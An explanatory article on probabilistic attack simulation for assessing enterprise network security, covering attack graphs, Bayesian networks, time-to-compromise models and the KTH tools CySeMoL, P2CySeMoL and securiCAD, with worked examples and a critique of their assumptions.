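# Probabilistic attack simulation over enterprise architecture models

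## What an attack simulation over an architecture model computes

Probabilistic attack simulation estimates how well an organisation's computer systems would withstand an intruder. An analyst describes the systems and their connections in a model. Software derives the attacks that the model permits, then calculates the probability that an attacker reaches each part, or how long the attacker needs. The simulation doesn't touch the real systems, so it also works for a network that is only planned. Much of the research comes from a group at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, which still uses the approach. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes automated defenders trained in a simulator of this kind.

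An attack simulation estimates how likely an attacker is to reach a target such as the customer database, and how soon, given an organization's systems and defenses. A list of known software flaws is a poor basis for this estimate because the danger of a flaw depends on where it is. Ekstedt, Afzal and colleagues (2023), in *Yet another cybersecurity risk assessment framework*, point out that the same severe flaw may be on a machine facing the internet or on one deep inside the network, and that the machine may be the attacker's final target or only a stepping stone. An assessment that counts missing patches does not distinguish between these cases.

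### From a description to an attack graph

An architecture model is a structured description of machines, software, networks, accounts, data and people, and how they connect. A model of a small office might include an employee's laptop, a file server and a database. An instance model is a model of one particular organisation that an analyst builds from the object types a tool provides.

An attack step is one thing an attacker can achieve against one asset, such as running code on the file server. A defense is a property of an asset, such as an installed patch, that blocks an attack step or makes it slower or less likely. An arrow from one attack step to another means that the first makes the second possible. The steps and arrows together form the attack graph.

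In the office, the graph starts with an email attachment that lets the attacker run code on the laptop. From there the attacker can take over the file server by exploiting a flaw in its file-sharing service, which the patch would fix, or by using an administrator's password left on the laptop. Either route is enough, so the graph joins them with an OR. Reading the database requires both a network connection and the database password, so the graph joins these with an AND. The firewall allows connections to the database only from the file server, and a script on that server contains the password, so an attacker who controls the file server has a good chance of getting both.

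A person can draw this graph by hand, but models of real enterprises have thousands or millions of attack steps, according to *System Attack Modeling Techniques Critical Information Infrastructure* (2021). The tools therefore generate the graph from general rules about types of asset. Nyberg and colleagues give an example from coreLang, a set of such rules for ordinary IT networks, in which the step "eavesdrop" on a network leads to the step "attemptRead" on any data associated with that network. The tools apply this rule wherever the instance model contains a network with data attached.

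The simulation also needs an attacker profile, which gives the attacker's assumed skill, tools, time and starting position. An outsider with one week and public tools has to begin with the email, while a dishonest employee begins on the laptop.

### Probabilities on the graph

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Each variable has a table with one row for each combination of its parents' values. The figures below are invented for the office and assume an outside attacker with one week. The probability of achieving a step is zero if the attacker has not achieved the preceding one.

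| Variable | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Patch present on file server | none | 0.7 |
| Attacker runs code on laptop | none | 0.5 |
| Attacker runs code on file server | laptop taken, patch present | 0.2 |
| Attacker runs code on file server | laptop taken, patch missing | 0.8 |
| Attacker reads database | file server taken | 0.5 |

The manager is only 70% sure that the patch is installed, and the network can include that uncertainty. Averaged over both possibilities, an attacker on the laptop takes the file server with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. The probability of reaching the database is then 0.5 × 0.38 × 0.5, or 9.5%. If the manager makes sure the patch is installed, this drops to 5%. If the patch remains uncertain but the attacker is the dishonest employee, who is already on the laptop, the probability is 19%. The same tables also allow reasoning backwards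 from evidence. If investigators find an intruder on the file server, the probability that the patch was missing rises from 30% to 63%.

Exact calculation can require a lot of computation on large graphs. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a survey of more than 30 graphical methods, note that the amount can in theory grow exponentially, though they consider it acceptable in practice. The usual alternative is Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer uses the stated probabilities to decide at random whether the patch is present, whether the email works, and so on down the graph, then records whether the attacker reached the database. The result is the share of runs in which the attacker succeeded. With 10,000 runs, the office example would give 9.5% with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. More runs reduce that error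 but don't correct mistakes in the input probabilities, such as a table entry of 0.8 that should have been 0.4.

### Time to compromise

Time to compromise (TTC) is the time that an attacker needs to reach a given attack step. Nobody knows it in advance, so it is a random variable. *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems* (2016) writes its distribution as q(t) = P(T ≤ t), the probability that the compromise has happened by time t. The probability of success within one week is the value of q(t) at seven days, so it applies only to that deadline.

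Very different curves can pass through that point. Suppose one server is compromised on the first day if the attacker has a working exploit, which has a probability of 40%, and otherwise is never compromised. A second server is compromised at a constant rate, after 13.7 days on average. Both have a 40% chance of being compromised within a week. After one day, however, the probability is 40% for the first server and 7% for the second, and after thirty days it is 40% and 89%. A company whose monitoring team catches intruders within two days would be better off with the second server, while a company with a patient attacker and no monitoring would be better off with the first. The average time to compromise can't replace the curve either, because it isn't finite for a server that may never be compromised.

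Monte Carlo simulation can produce the whole curve. In each run, the computer draws a duration for every attack step, finds the attacker's quickest path through the graph and records when the attacker reaches the database. The share of runs in which the attacker arrives by day t estimates P(T ≤ t). *A Meta Language for Threat Modeling and Attack Simulations* (Johnson, Lagerström and Ekstedt, 2018) describes attack simulation as tracing the steps an attacker takes towards sensitive assets and estimating the time this takes.

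### Earlier methods and where their numbers came from

Security engineers borrowed the idea of such diagrams from the study of equipment failures. Kordy and colleagues trace them to the threat logic trees that Weiss published in 1991, which later authors developed into attack trees. The root of an attack tree is the attacker's goal, which the analyst splits into subgoals with AND and OR until only basic actions remain. To get a quantitative result, the analyst gives each basic action a value, such as a cost or a probability, and combines the values up to the root. The arithmetic is easy, but the analyst has to think of the attacks and supply every value. Combining probabilities also requires an additional assumption, for instance that all the basic actions are independent of each other.

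Attack graph tools took over that part of the work. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) credits Phillips and Swiler with the graph formulation and Sheyner and colleagues with its automatic generation by model checking, which exhaustively searches a system's possible states. MulVAL recast the task as logic programming to make it scale, and NetSPA extended it to enterprise networks. Both tools, like Topological Vulnerability Analysis (TVA), work from the output of vulnerability scanners, which probe machines for known flaws. Scanner data saves the user much typing, but it requires an existing network and reveals little about unpublished flaws or employees who open attachments. A path in the graph shows that an attack is possible, but not how long it would take.

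In April 2005, a group at Idaho National Laboratory was asked to quantify how much a set of security improvements had reduced the risk to a SCADA system, which monitors and controls industrial equipment. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) reviewed the available methods and found none that estimated how long an attacker needs to compromise a component, so they built a formula. It averages over three situations. In the first, the attacker already has an exploit for one of the component's known flaws, and using it takes one working day. In the second, the attacker has no such exploit but may find or write one, at 5.8 days per attempt. In the third, no known flaw is usable, and the attacker has to wait for a new one.

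The probability of the quick case is 1 − e^(−vm/k), where v is the number of known flaws on the component, m is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and k is the total number of known flaws in a public database, which was 9,447 at the time. The most exposed component of the SCADA system had 19 flaws, and an expert attacker in the model has 450 exploits, so the probability is 0.60. An expert can exploit any known flaw at the first attempt, so the expected time is 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5.8, or about 2.9 days.

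The improvements removed 86% of the flaws in the whole system but only 8 of the 19 on this component, which was on the attacker's best route. The expert's expected time rose from 2.9 days to 3.8, and a beginner's from 13.2 to 15.2. Even with no known flaws left, the expert would have needed only 21 days. Counting closed flaws without considering the architecture would have greatly overstated the gain.

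The inputs were weak. McQueen and colleagues chose the one-day figure "somewhat arbitrarily" and set the skill levels from one expert's judgement of 20 flaws and a postulated growth in the number of exploits. They did not validate the resulting times, and they used only expected values, not full distributions. They also noted that the formula treats each component alone, although compromises of two components that share flaws are not independent events. The companion paper, *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006), placed the times on a "compromise graph" whose nodes are stages of an attack. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) lists later models that build on the metric, including one that links the times to published severity scores for individual flaws.

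### A template in place of an expert

The KTH group wanted to spare users from supplying either the attack graph or its probabilities. Its early work concerned electric utilities, whose control systems had become connected to their office networks (Sommestad, 2009, *Probabilistic Relational Models for Security Risk Analysis*). Sommestad's later thesis, *A framework and theory for cyber security assessments*, explains that architecture data is costly for a decision maker at a utility to collect, and that it is hard to know which variables matter or what their values mean for security. The group decided that researchers would build the relations between attacks and defenses into the tool once, with probabilities, and the user would only describe the architecture. This work produced CySeMoL. *A Manual for the Cyber Security Modeling Language* (Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues, 2014) requires its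 users to model only their assets and the connections between them. KTH presents the tool as usable without a security expert at hand.

A Bayesian network alone does not allow this, because its tables are specific to one set of machines. A company with forty servers would need a different network from a company with three. The group therefore used the probabilistic relational model (PRM), a template that turns any instance model of a given kind into a Bayesian network.

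The paper that introduced CySeMoL explains the idea with an example from outside security, in which a system's availability depends on whether its administrator is certified. The template has two classes, System and Administrator, a relation between them, and a single table, which might give an availability of 99% under a certified administrator and 95% otherwise (these figures are invented). If an organisation has three systems and two administrators, one of whom looks after two of the systems, the template generates a network of five variables and uses the same table for all three systems. The two systems that share an administrator also share a parent in the network, so if nobody knows whether that person is certified, an outage in one system lowers the probability that the other is available. The Idaho formula left out this kind of dependence. A PRM can represent it, provided that the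 template contains a class for the common cause and the user draws the connection.

In symbols, the probability of a complete set of values is a product over all objects x and all their attributes A:

P(all values) = ∏ₓ ∏_A P(x.A | parents of x.A)

In *A Tool for Enterprise Architecture Analysis using the PRM formalism*, Buschle, Ullberg and colleagues list three ways this rule differs from the ordinary one for Bayesian networks. The variables are attributes of objects, a variable's parents depend on how its object connects to others, and objects of the same class use the same probabilities.

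*A probabilistic relational model for security risk analysis* (Sommestad, Ekstedt and Johnson, 2010) applied probabilistic relational models to security. It proposed abstract classes from which a modeller can derive more specific ones for a given field. Once someone has filled in the conditional probability tables, which the paper leaves open, an instance model that states only the assets and their relations yields a risk figure, the probability of an incident multiplied by the loss.

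Buschle and colleagues tried such a template on a substation of a Swedish power company in November 2009. Their classes included firewalls, network zones, services and hosts. If an attacker can reconfigure a firewall, it may stop functioning, and the attacker may then be able to connect to a service behind it. Once connected, the attacker may be able to exploit a flaw in the service and use it to run malware on the host, unless a working malware scanner blocks the malware. Users who install programs on the host give the attacker another way into it. The researchers built the instance model from interviews with a system administrator and from system documentation. The template's structure came from a literature review, but its probabilities were one security researcher's subjective estimates.

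## CySeMoL: one week, one penetration tester, one probability

The probabilities in the template that KTH tried on the Swedish substation came from a single researcher. For the Cyber Security Modeling Language (CySeMoL), the group took them from published studies and surveys of security experts, and it widened the template from substations to whole enterprises. Much of the work was part of VIKING, an EU-funded project on power grid control systems that ran from November 2008 to November 2011. Sommestad, Ekstedt and Holm described the resulting tool in *The Cyber Security Modeling Language* (2013).

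The user describes an architecture, then chooses the attacker's starting point and target. CySeMoL returns the probability that a professional penetration tester, someone organisations hire to break into their systems, could reach the target within one week using publicly available tools.

### What the user describes

A metamodel defines the types of object a user can include in an instance model and the rules for connecting them. CySeMoL's metamodel has 22 classes, 102 attributes and 32 relationships. Some classes are ordinary parts of an IT environment, such as operating systems, services and data flows. The VIKING Consortium's *Summary of VIKING results* also lists security classes, including firewalls, intrusion detection systems and patch management processes. The patch management class is useful to someone who can't check every machine but knows how the company handles updates.

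Some attributes describe defenses, such as whether an operating system uses non-executable memory, which protects against injected code. Others represent attack steps, and the software calculates their probabilities from the rest of the model. A relationship connects two objects, such as a service and the operating system it runs on. When the user draws a relationship, the template adds the corresponding arrows between attack steps.

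CySeMoL users can't change the attacker. The researchers based every survey question behind the tool on a professional penetration tester with a week to prepare, so the answers are valid only for that kind of attacker. A utility would get the same probability whether it was worried about a foreign intelligence service or a teenager. To offer a choice of attackers, the researchers would have had to survey the experts again for each one.

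### Logical and uncertain dependencies

In *A cyber security modeling language* (Holm, 2011), each probability is the chance that a given attacker can accomplish a given attack step under certain conditions, which may be earlier attack steps or facts about the architecture. Many combinations of conditions don't require an expert's estimate. For example, an attacker who has no connection to a service can't send it an exploit, so the probability is zero. About 82% of the entries in CySeMoL's probability tables express logical preconditions of this sort. The remaining entries are uncertain, with values between zero and one.

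In remote code execution, an attacker uses a flaw in a program to run code on a machine over the network. The attacker first has to be able to connect to the vulnerable service. This depends on the network, including which zone the attacker already controls and what traffic the firewalls allow. Without a connection, the attack fails even if the software is vulnerable.

The service must also have a vulnerability that is severe enough. CySeMoL classifies vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard for rating the severity of software flaws. Holm reports a study that compared 15 metrics built from CVSS data with the time to compromise in 41 successful attacks. CVSS data alone did not portray a system's security accurately, although metrics that used more of the data did better. A rating therefore helps establish that a serious flaw exists, but it is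 a much weaker guide to how long an attacker needs to exploit it.

If the attacker can connect and the flaw is there, memory protections still make the flaw harder to exploit. With non-executable memory, the processor refuses to run code from areas meant for data, which is where an attacker's input usually arrives. Address space layout randomisation loads parts of a program at unpredictable locations, so the attacker doesn't know where to redirect the program. Skilled attackers can get around both, for example by chaining together pieces of code the program already contains, so these protections lower the probability that the attack succeeds but don't reduce it to zero.

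Traffic inspection has a similar effect. A device between the attacker and the service examines the content of messages and blocks those that resemble an exploit. It may miss an exploit that the attacker has disguised or written from scratch.

A simplified table for this attack shows why so many entries follow from logic. Suppose it has five yes-or-no parents: connection, vulnerability, non-executable memory, address randomisation and traffic inspection. These give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. In 24 of them the attacker lacks the connection, the vulnerability or both, so the entry is zero, and only the other eight need an estimate.

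For the uncertain entries, the group used surveys. In *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*, Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) asked experts about 16 scenarios for attacks on servers and eight for attacks on clients, the programs with which people use a service. Expected success rates ranged from 15% to 67% for servers and from 43% to 67% for clients, so the conditions in the survey made less difference to the estimates for clients.

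Logical entries mostly determine which attacks are possible. Once a path exists, its probability depends on the uncertain steps along it, for which the tool relies on expert judgement. The high share of logical entries therefore doesn't make the final percentage 82% certain.

Logical entries can also contain mistakes. In 2014, Holm and colleagues corrected an error in a later version of the tool that affected online password guessing. In one configuration, the attacker's probability of success was 0.6, and switching on an additional password check raised it to 1 instead of lowering it to 0. The developers noticed because the result was absurd. An error that moved the probability in the expected direction, but by the wrong amount, would have been harder to spot.

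### How uncertain the estimates are

The VIKING Consortium printed one of the tool's tables. It covers a denial-of-service attack that disables a computer by exploiting how it handles messages rather than by flooding it with traffic.

| Target's software | Probability of success with login credentials | Probability of success without them |
|---|---|---|
| Has a known vulnerability | 0.72 | 0.53 |
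| Has no known vulnerability | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Removing the vulnerability reduces the success rate of an attacker without credentials from 53% to 38%, but the attack is still quite likely to work. All four entries are uncertain because the attack is possible under any combination of the two conditions.

The experts also gave a range for each estimate. For the entry of 0.72, they put, on average, a 5% chance on the true value being below 0.32 and a 5% chance on it being above 0.95. CySeMoL uses only the 0.72 in its calculations.

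For a single attack this makes no difference, because the probability of success is the mean of the possible rates. It matters when an attacker has to succeed several times at the same unknown rate. Suppose the true rate is either 0.50 or 0.94, with equal probability, so that the mean is again 0.72, and an attacker has to disable three similar computers. Using the mean gives a probability of success of 0.72³, or 37%. Averaging over the two possible rates gives (0.50³ + 0.94³)/2, or 48%. The first figure is too low because it treats the three attacks as independent, although they all share the same unknown rate.

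The VIKING Consortium advised users to treat the percentages with care and to use them for comparing alternatives. In its example, an architecture with a 10% probability of a successful attack is on average more resilient than one with 30%, even though both figures are uncertain. Such a comparison is reasonable when the two architectures depend on the same table entries. If the experts overestimated the success of server exploits, they did so for both designs, and the ranking probably still holds. The comparison is less reliable when a company chooses between, say, better traffic inspection and staff awareness training, because those options depend on different estimates, and one may well be too high and the other too low.

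### Scoring an attack path

An attack path is a sequence of attack steps from the attacker's starting point to the target. CySeMoL lists the paths that the architecture allows and calculates a probability for each. When calculating a path's probability, it sets the probability of every attack step outside that path to zero. In effect, the attacker chooses a route in advance and attempts nothing else. For each starting point and target, CySeMoL reports the highest of these path probabilities.

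Under this rule, each percentage belongs to a route that the user can inspect, so it is easy to see which steps a new defense would affect. But the rule ignores that real attackers change their plans. If two independent routes to a server each have a 20% chance of success, the tool reports 20%. An attacker with enough time to try both succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. With five such routes, the probability would be 67%, and the tool would still report 20%. An organisation that closed four of the five would see no improvement in its score, even though it would be much safer.

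Steps outside the path can also help an attacker along it. In the denial-of-service table, an attacker succeeds with probability 0.53 without credentials and 0.72 with them. If the path doesn't include stealing credentials, the tool uses 0.53, even for an intruder who found the password on another machine.

Both omissions make the result too low, but the time limit may make it too high. The experts estimated the success of each attack for a tester with one week of preparation, and CySeMoL multiplies such estimates along the path without dividing the week between the steps. A path with four difficult exploits could therefore give the attacker closer to four weeks of preparation, though the result is labelled as one week. We can't say in general which error is larger, but the score is probably too low for a short path in a network with many alternatives and may be too high for a long path in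 a network with few.

### Nineteen steps to an engineering server

Sommestad, Ekstedt and Holm published a 19-step attack path from the internet to an engineering server, a type of machine that engineers use to configure a control system. The attacker's cumulative probability of success falls from 33% early on the path to 1% at its end.

In percentage points, the beginning looks like the most expensive part for the attacker, since it removes 67 of the original 100. The better measure is the share of attackers who get through. One in three survives the beginning of the path, but of those who do, only about one in 33 reaches the server. The later steps protect it far more. (The final figure is rounded, so the ratio could be anywhere from about one in 22 to one in 66.)

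The probability of an attack path depends less on its length than on its uncertain steps, and a few of these are enough to make it low. A step that follows logically from the previous one, such as connecting to a neighbouring service after taking over a machine with access to it, has a conditional probability of one and so doesn't lower the probability of the path. Suppose, as an invented example, that the attacker exploits one client program and then two servers, with any number of logical steps in between. At the lowest success rates in the survey by Sommestad and colleagues, the probability is 0.43 × 0.15 × 0.15, or 1%, so three exploits can account for a result as low as the one for the engineering server. Under the conditions with the highest success rates, the probability for the same three exploits is 0.67³, or 30%.

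Halving the success rate of any one step halves the probability of reaching the server, from 1% to 0.5%, wherever the step falls on the path. But a defense near the internet also protects other targets whose paths begin the same way. One directly in front of the engineering server also protects that server against attacks that start elsewhere, including those by a dishonest employee.

A figure of 1% for this path is the chance that a competent attacker succeeds after choosing this target and spending the time on it. It isn't the company's overall chance of losing the server, because CySeMoL doesn't estimate how often such attacks happen. The figure also covers only one starting point. The VIKING Consortium recommended that users analyse several pairs of starting points and targets to get a fuller view of an architecture. Four possible entry points and ten important machines would give forty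 results, and the tool has no rule for combining them into one.

### Use in the power sector

Sommestad, Ekstedt and Holm applied CySeMoL in three case studies in the Swedish power sector. KTH describes its case studies with the tool as successful and lists SCADA systems, substation automation and office environments among the systems studied. The case studies are evidence that people could model real installations with these 22 classes and get usable results, but they don't show whether a path with a score of 10% would defeat nine out of ten penetration testers. That requires comparing the estimates with independent judgements or actual attacks. The developers did have security professionals rate the tool's assessments alongside those of human experts, in what they called a Turing test.

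The VIKING project also applied CySeMoL to 13 fictional attacks, which it called story boards. Each began with a prose account of who attacked a power company and why, with characters borrowed mostly from Nordic mythology. In one, the attacker uses a remote workstation to open circuit breakers. In another, unencrypted communication with a substation lets the attacker interrupt the power supply. The researchers turned each story into assumptions about the architecture, and CySeMoL calculated the probability that the attack would compromise the control system.

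A second simulator then estimated the economic loss from the resulting blackout in four virtual European countries. The researchers proposed countermeasures for each story and ran CySeMoL again to obtain a lower probability. They now had both parts of a risk estimate, the probability of an incident and its cost, which the group's 2010 template was in principle meant to provide.

The exercise mainly demonstrated how to use the tool. The researchers did not claim to have found the most efficient countermeasures, and they didn't consider how expensive or difficult they would be to introduce. A manager could learn that a measure lowers the probability of an attack, but not whether the money would be better spent elsewhere. The project also left out unknown kinds of attack, which the VIKING Consortium thought might be the most dangerous.

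### The limits its developers named

CySeMoL covers confidentiality poorly because its developers had power companies in mind, which care most that the control system keeps working and that nobody tampers with its commands, and less about theft of information. This priority affects which attacks and defenses the template contains, so a company that mainly wants to protect trade secrets can't fix this gap by modelling its systems more carefully. According to the VIKING Consortium, the tool also covered social engineering (tricking people into giving access), physical attacks and information security management only in a rudimentary way. It left out deterrence and recovery measures.

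CySeMoL's probabilities go out of date. The VIKING Consortium described them as a snapshot of knowledge from about 2010 that would need updating as attackers and defenders learned more. This weakens one of the arguments for such a tool. Holm and colleagues point out that an expert's assessment of a company is valid only for the time it was made, the parts of the architecture the expert examined and that expert's competence. CySeMoL does better on coverage, since a user can extend or change the model and recalculate. But its tables also contain experts' opinions, which age just as a consultant's report does. Their age is harder to notice in CySeMoL, because a new calculation looks current even when it uses old probabilities, while a report has a date on its cover.

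Modelling also takes a lot of work, as *A framework and theory for cyber security assessments* acknowledges. Someone has to find out which services run on which machines, which connections the firewalls allow and which protections are active, then keep the model up to date as these change. Other researchers have tried to avoid this manual work with systems such as Malcoda, described in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), which automatically gathers data from security products a company already has and builds its Bayesian graph from that data. Like the scanner-based tools, Malcoda needs an existing network.

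Of CySeMoL's limits, the group addressed the single attacker profile most directly. The VIKING Consortium said further study was needed to show how well the figures represented highly capable, persistent attackers or amateurs with borrowed tools. In the successor version, Holm and colleagues made the attacker's available time an input, so a user could model an attack lasting a day or a month as well as a week.

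## P2CySeMoL and securiCAD: from a fixed week to a distribution over time

CySeMoL calculated its percentages for an attacker who had one week and committed to a single path. In its successor, P2CySeMoL (the Predictive, Probabilistic Cyber Security Modeling Language), the user sets the attacker's time, and the attacker tries every route that the architecture allows. *P2CySeMoL* (Holm, Shahzad and colleagues, 2015) presents the tool as fast enough for large models.

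The manual for version 2.2, which Holm and colleagues published in May 2014 under the old name CySeMoL, lists 23 types of asset, 59 attack steps, 58 defenses and 51 relationships between assets. The code runs to 5,210 lines. Users see little of this, because when they drag an operating system into a model, the software adds its seven defenses and nine attack steps, already connected.

The method of calculation also changed. According to Hindriks's *Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber Security Modelling Language models using Probabilistic Logic* (2016), CySeMoL generated one large Bayesian network from its template and estimated the probabilities by random sampling. P2CySeMoL also uses sampling, but instead of building a network, it draws many random versions of the architecture and runs a short search program on each.

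### One sample, step by step

The user chooses the number of samples. For each one, the software makes a copy of the architecture in which nothing is uncertain. It randomly selects which objects exist in that copy. In the manual's example, a database server that may no longer be in service exists with probability 0.8, so about one copy in five lacks it.

The software also draws which defenses work. By default, an operating system has all its patches in 79% of the copies if its network has a formal patching process. Without such a process, the figure is 64% if a vulnerability scanner logs in to the machine, 30% if the scanner only probes it from outside, and zero if there is no scanner. Finally, the software draws whether each uncertain attack would work if the attacker tried it.

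The software then searches for the steps an attacker can reach. In Hindriks's example, an attacker called Fred has broken into a server room with connections to an engineering network and a corporate network, both of which lead to the same web server. Fred begins with one achieved step, physical access to the room. The software finds that this step lets him obtain an address on either network unless port security, which keeps unknown devices off a network, prevents it. The administrator has switched port security off on the engineering network, so Fred gets an address there in every sample. The model doesn't specify the setting for the corporate network, so the software picks on or off at random.

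Suppose Fred wins the coin toss. The software adds both addresses to the list of achieved steps, then checks which new steps the list makes possible, such as connecting to the web server. It adds those steps and checks again. A step that requires two others becomes possible only when both are on the list. When a round adds nothing, the software records the list. The probability of an attack step is the share of samples in which the attacker reached it, so Fred has about a 50% chance of getting onto the corporate network.

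That 50% comes from a gap in the model and isn't an estimate of how many companies use port security. Before version 2.1, the software assumed that such unspecified defenses worked, so Fred would never have joined the corporate network. The new default is more cautious, but it draws each network's setting independently. With two networks whose settings are unknown, at least one is open in 75% of the samples. If one administrator configured both the same way, the correct figure would be 50%.

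Because the search follows every open route, alternative routes now add to the attacker's chances, which they didn't in CySeMoL.

The drawback is computing time, which Hindriks puts at about two minutes for a model with 200 assets. That is acceptable when designing a network but too slow for TNO, the Dutch research organisation where Hindriks worked, which wanted to reassess live networks within seconds. Hindriks therefore translated the model into ProbLog, a programming language that derives probabilities from logical rules, but the translated version was no faster on larger models.

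### Evidence and rare events

Users can also enter known facts, which the software can handle in two ways. One is to discard every sample that contradicts the facts, which allows the same backwards reasoning as the office example in the first section. This is slow when the observed event is rare. If the event has a probability of 1%, only about 100 of 10,000 samples remain.

Version 2.1 added a faster method, which overwrites the value and keeps all the samples. The manual instructs users to select this method for their calculations but warns against applying it to attack steps. If it were applied to the attack on the office's file server, the server would count as compromised in every sample, but the patch would still be missing in 30% of them, the same share as if no intruder had been found. The result would therefore not help investigators work out how the intruder got in.

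The number of samples matters most for well-protected assets. Suppose the true probability p of reaching a server is 1%, as in the published CySeMoL path to an engineering server. With n samples, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 samples, which the manual uses in an illustration and calls "a rather low number", the standard error is about one percentage point, as large as the probability itself. The tool would report 0% in 37% of such analyses, because the attacker doesn't reach the server in any sample, and 2% or more in 26%.

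With 10,000 samples, the standard error drops to 0.1 percentage points, and about 95% of analyses give a result between 0.8% and 1.2%. A company that reduced the risk from 1% to 0.5% would see the improvement with 10,000 samples, but with 100 it could easily see an increase. The results are coloured on a scale from green at 0% through yellow at 50% to red at 100%, so a server at 2% looks much like one at 0%.

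### A time limit for each step

P2CySeMoL's attacker is still a professional penetration tester with public tools. The manual gives the attacker's time in workdays, and Hindriks gives the default as five. The limit applies to each attack step separately, although the default resembles CySeMoL's week. A setting of 20 therefore allows 20 workdays for each step, not a month for the whole attack.

Suppose an attacker has to complete two exploits one after the other. Each takes a random time with a constant rate of 0.2 per workday, the rate Hindriks uses to illustrate the formula. The probability of finishing one of them within five days is 1 − e^(−0.2 × 5), or 63%. P2CySeMoL gives each exploit its own five days, so it calculates the probability of completing both as 0.63 × 0.63, or 40%. This is too high for an attacker with five days in total, who would succeed with a probability of 26%, and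 too low for one with ten days in total, who would succeed with a probability of 59%.

As Hindriks points out, using the same time for every step lets the tool return a single probability but makes it impossible to estimate a time to compromise. Repeating the analysis with one, five and twenty days gives a curve, but its horizontal axis shows days per step rather than total attack time, so a security team that needs ten days to notice an intruder can't read its risk from the curve.

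### What the formula implies about training staff

For obtaining a password by social engineering, the manual gives the probability of success within t workdays as

P(success) = 1 − e^(−λt)

The rate λ is 0.0715 if the person has had security awareness training and 0.241 otherwise. The attacker must also be able to reach the login.

| Workdays spent on the step | Trained person | Untrained person |
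|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 38% |
| 5 | 30% | 70% |
| 10 | 51% | 91% |
| 20 | 76% | 99% |

Training cuts the attacker's chance of success by 40 percentage points over five days, but by only 23 points over 20 days, by which time three out of four trained people have given up their password. The average time until someone gives up their password is the inverse of the rate, about 14 workdays for a trained person and four for an untrained one. In this model, training therefore delays the attacker by around ten workdays on average. It is most useful to an organisation that can use the delay, for instance because employees report suspicious messages and someone acts on the reports.

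The formula applies to one person's account. If ten trained employees have separate accounts on the same system and the attacker can try all of them, the probability that at least one employee gives in within five days is 1 − 0.70¹⁰, or 97%, assuming independence. But the manual allows a Person object to represent either an individual or a type of individual, and a user who models the ten employees as one object with one account gets 30%. Both models follow the manual, so anyone comparing results from two organisations needs to know how each represented its staff.

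### The exponential assumption against detected intrusions

The formula describes an exponential distribution, which has a constant rate. If the attacker hasn't succeeded after 50 days, the chance of success on the next day is the same as it was on the first. This makes the arithmetic easy, but it is a strong assumption about people, because an employee who has ignored 50 days of deceptive messages is probably harder to deceive than the average colleague.

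Holm tested a related assumption in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014). Security researchers often treat intrusions as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate and the times between them are exponentially distributed. Holm analysed all the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution fitted the number of intrusions and the times between them significantly better than the Poisson model did, and a Pareto distribution was the better fit for the time to the first intrusion. The time to compromise also tended to shorten with each further intrusion on the same computer.

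Log-normal and Pareto distributions can have many short times alongside a few extremely long ones. A plausible reason for this pattern is that some computers have careless users or poor maintenance and suffer one intrusion after another, while others go years without one. A single constant rate averages over these differences.

The study doesn't directly test the rates for social engineering. Its times include periods when nobody was attacking the computer, whereas P2CySeMoL assumes a tester working on the step. The study also covers only detected intrusions. P2CySeMoL uses log-normal, gamma and Pareto distributions for some other steps.

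Still, the choice matters when a user needs probabilities for times without data. Suppose that 40% of trained employees fall for a deception after 3.6 workdays on average and the other 60% never do. The attacker's probability of success within five days is 30%, as in the manual's formula, but by day 20 it is 40% instead of the formula's 76%. An experiment that ended after a week might not reveal whether training stops most attacks for good, as in this example, or only delays them, as the formula implies.

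### Errors in the rules

Version 2.2 corrected the password bug described in the previous section, in which an extra defense helped the attacker. According to the manual, someone found the bug while trying different combinations of defenses. Developers could do this systematically by switching on each defense in turn and flagging every case where that helps the attacker.

A table in the same manual would fail this test. It gives the attacker's success rates per workday for exploiting a service that the administrator doesn't know about, depending on three defenses: address space layout randomisation, non-executable memory and traffic inspection by an intrusion prevention system.

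| Address randomisation | Non-executable memory | Rate without intrusion prevention | Rate with intrusion prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.103 | 0.025 |
| On | Off | 0.155 | 0.288 |
| Off | On | 0.108 | 0.046 |
| Off | Off | 0.379 | 0.266 |

Switching on one defense while leaving the other two unchanged lowers the rate in ten of the twelve possible cases. With intrusion prevention on and non-executable memory off, adding address randomisation raises the rate slightly, from 0.266 to 0.288, which could be scatter in the estimates. The other exception is harder to attribute to scatter. When only address randomisation is on, adding intrusion prevention raises the rate from 0.155 to 0.288, which increases the attacker's chance of success over five workdays from 54% to 76%.

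The manual doesn't explain the figure. It may be a misprint or an odd result from the expert surveys behind the table. Security products have flaws of their own, so a defense can make things worse, but this attack step doesn't model any such flaw. A company with these settings that trusted the tool would conclude that it should turn off its intrusion prevention. Few users would find the entry in 5,210 lines of code, and in a large model its effect might be too small to notice.

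### securiCAD

The KTH researchers turned their work into a commercial product, securiCAD, through a spin-off company, foreseeti. Ekstedt, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Securi CAD by Foreseeti*, compare securiCAD to the computer-aided design tools engineers use to test a car or a building before building it. The user models an existing or planned IT environment, and securiCAD calculates where the environment is weak and which routes an attacker could take.

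securiCAD's library, securiLang, has assets such as networks, hosts, services and data flows, each with its own attack steps and defenses. In *Conceptual Abstraction of Attack Graphs*, Mao, Ekstedt and colleagues illustrate its rules with a login. If the login controls access to a host, the attacker can try it after gaining a user's access to that host, but if it protects a service, the attacker only has to connect to the service. Later versions of securiCAD also supported other attack languages, including ones written in MAL.

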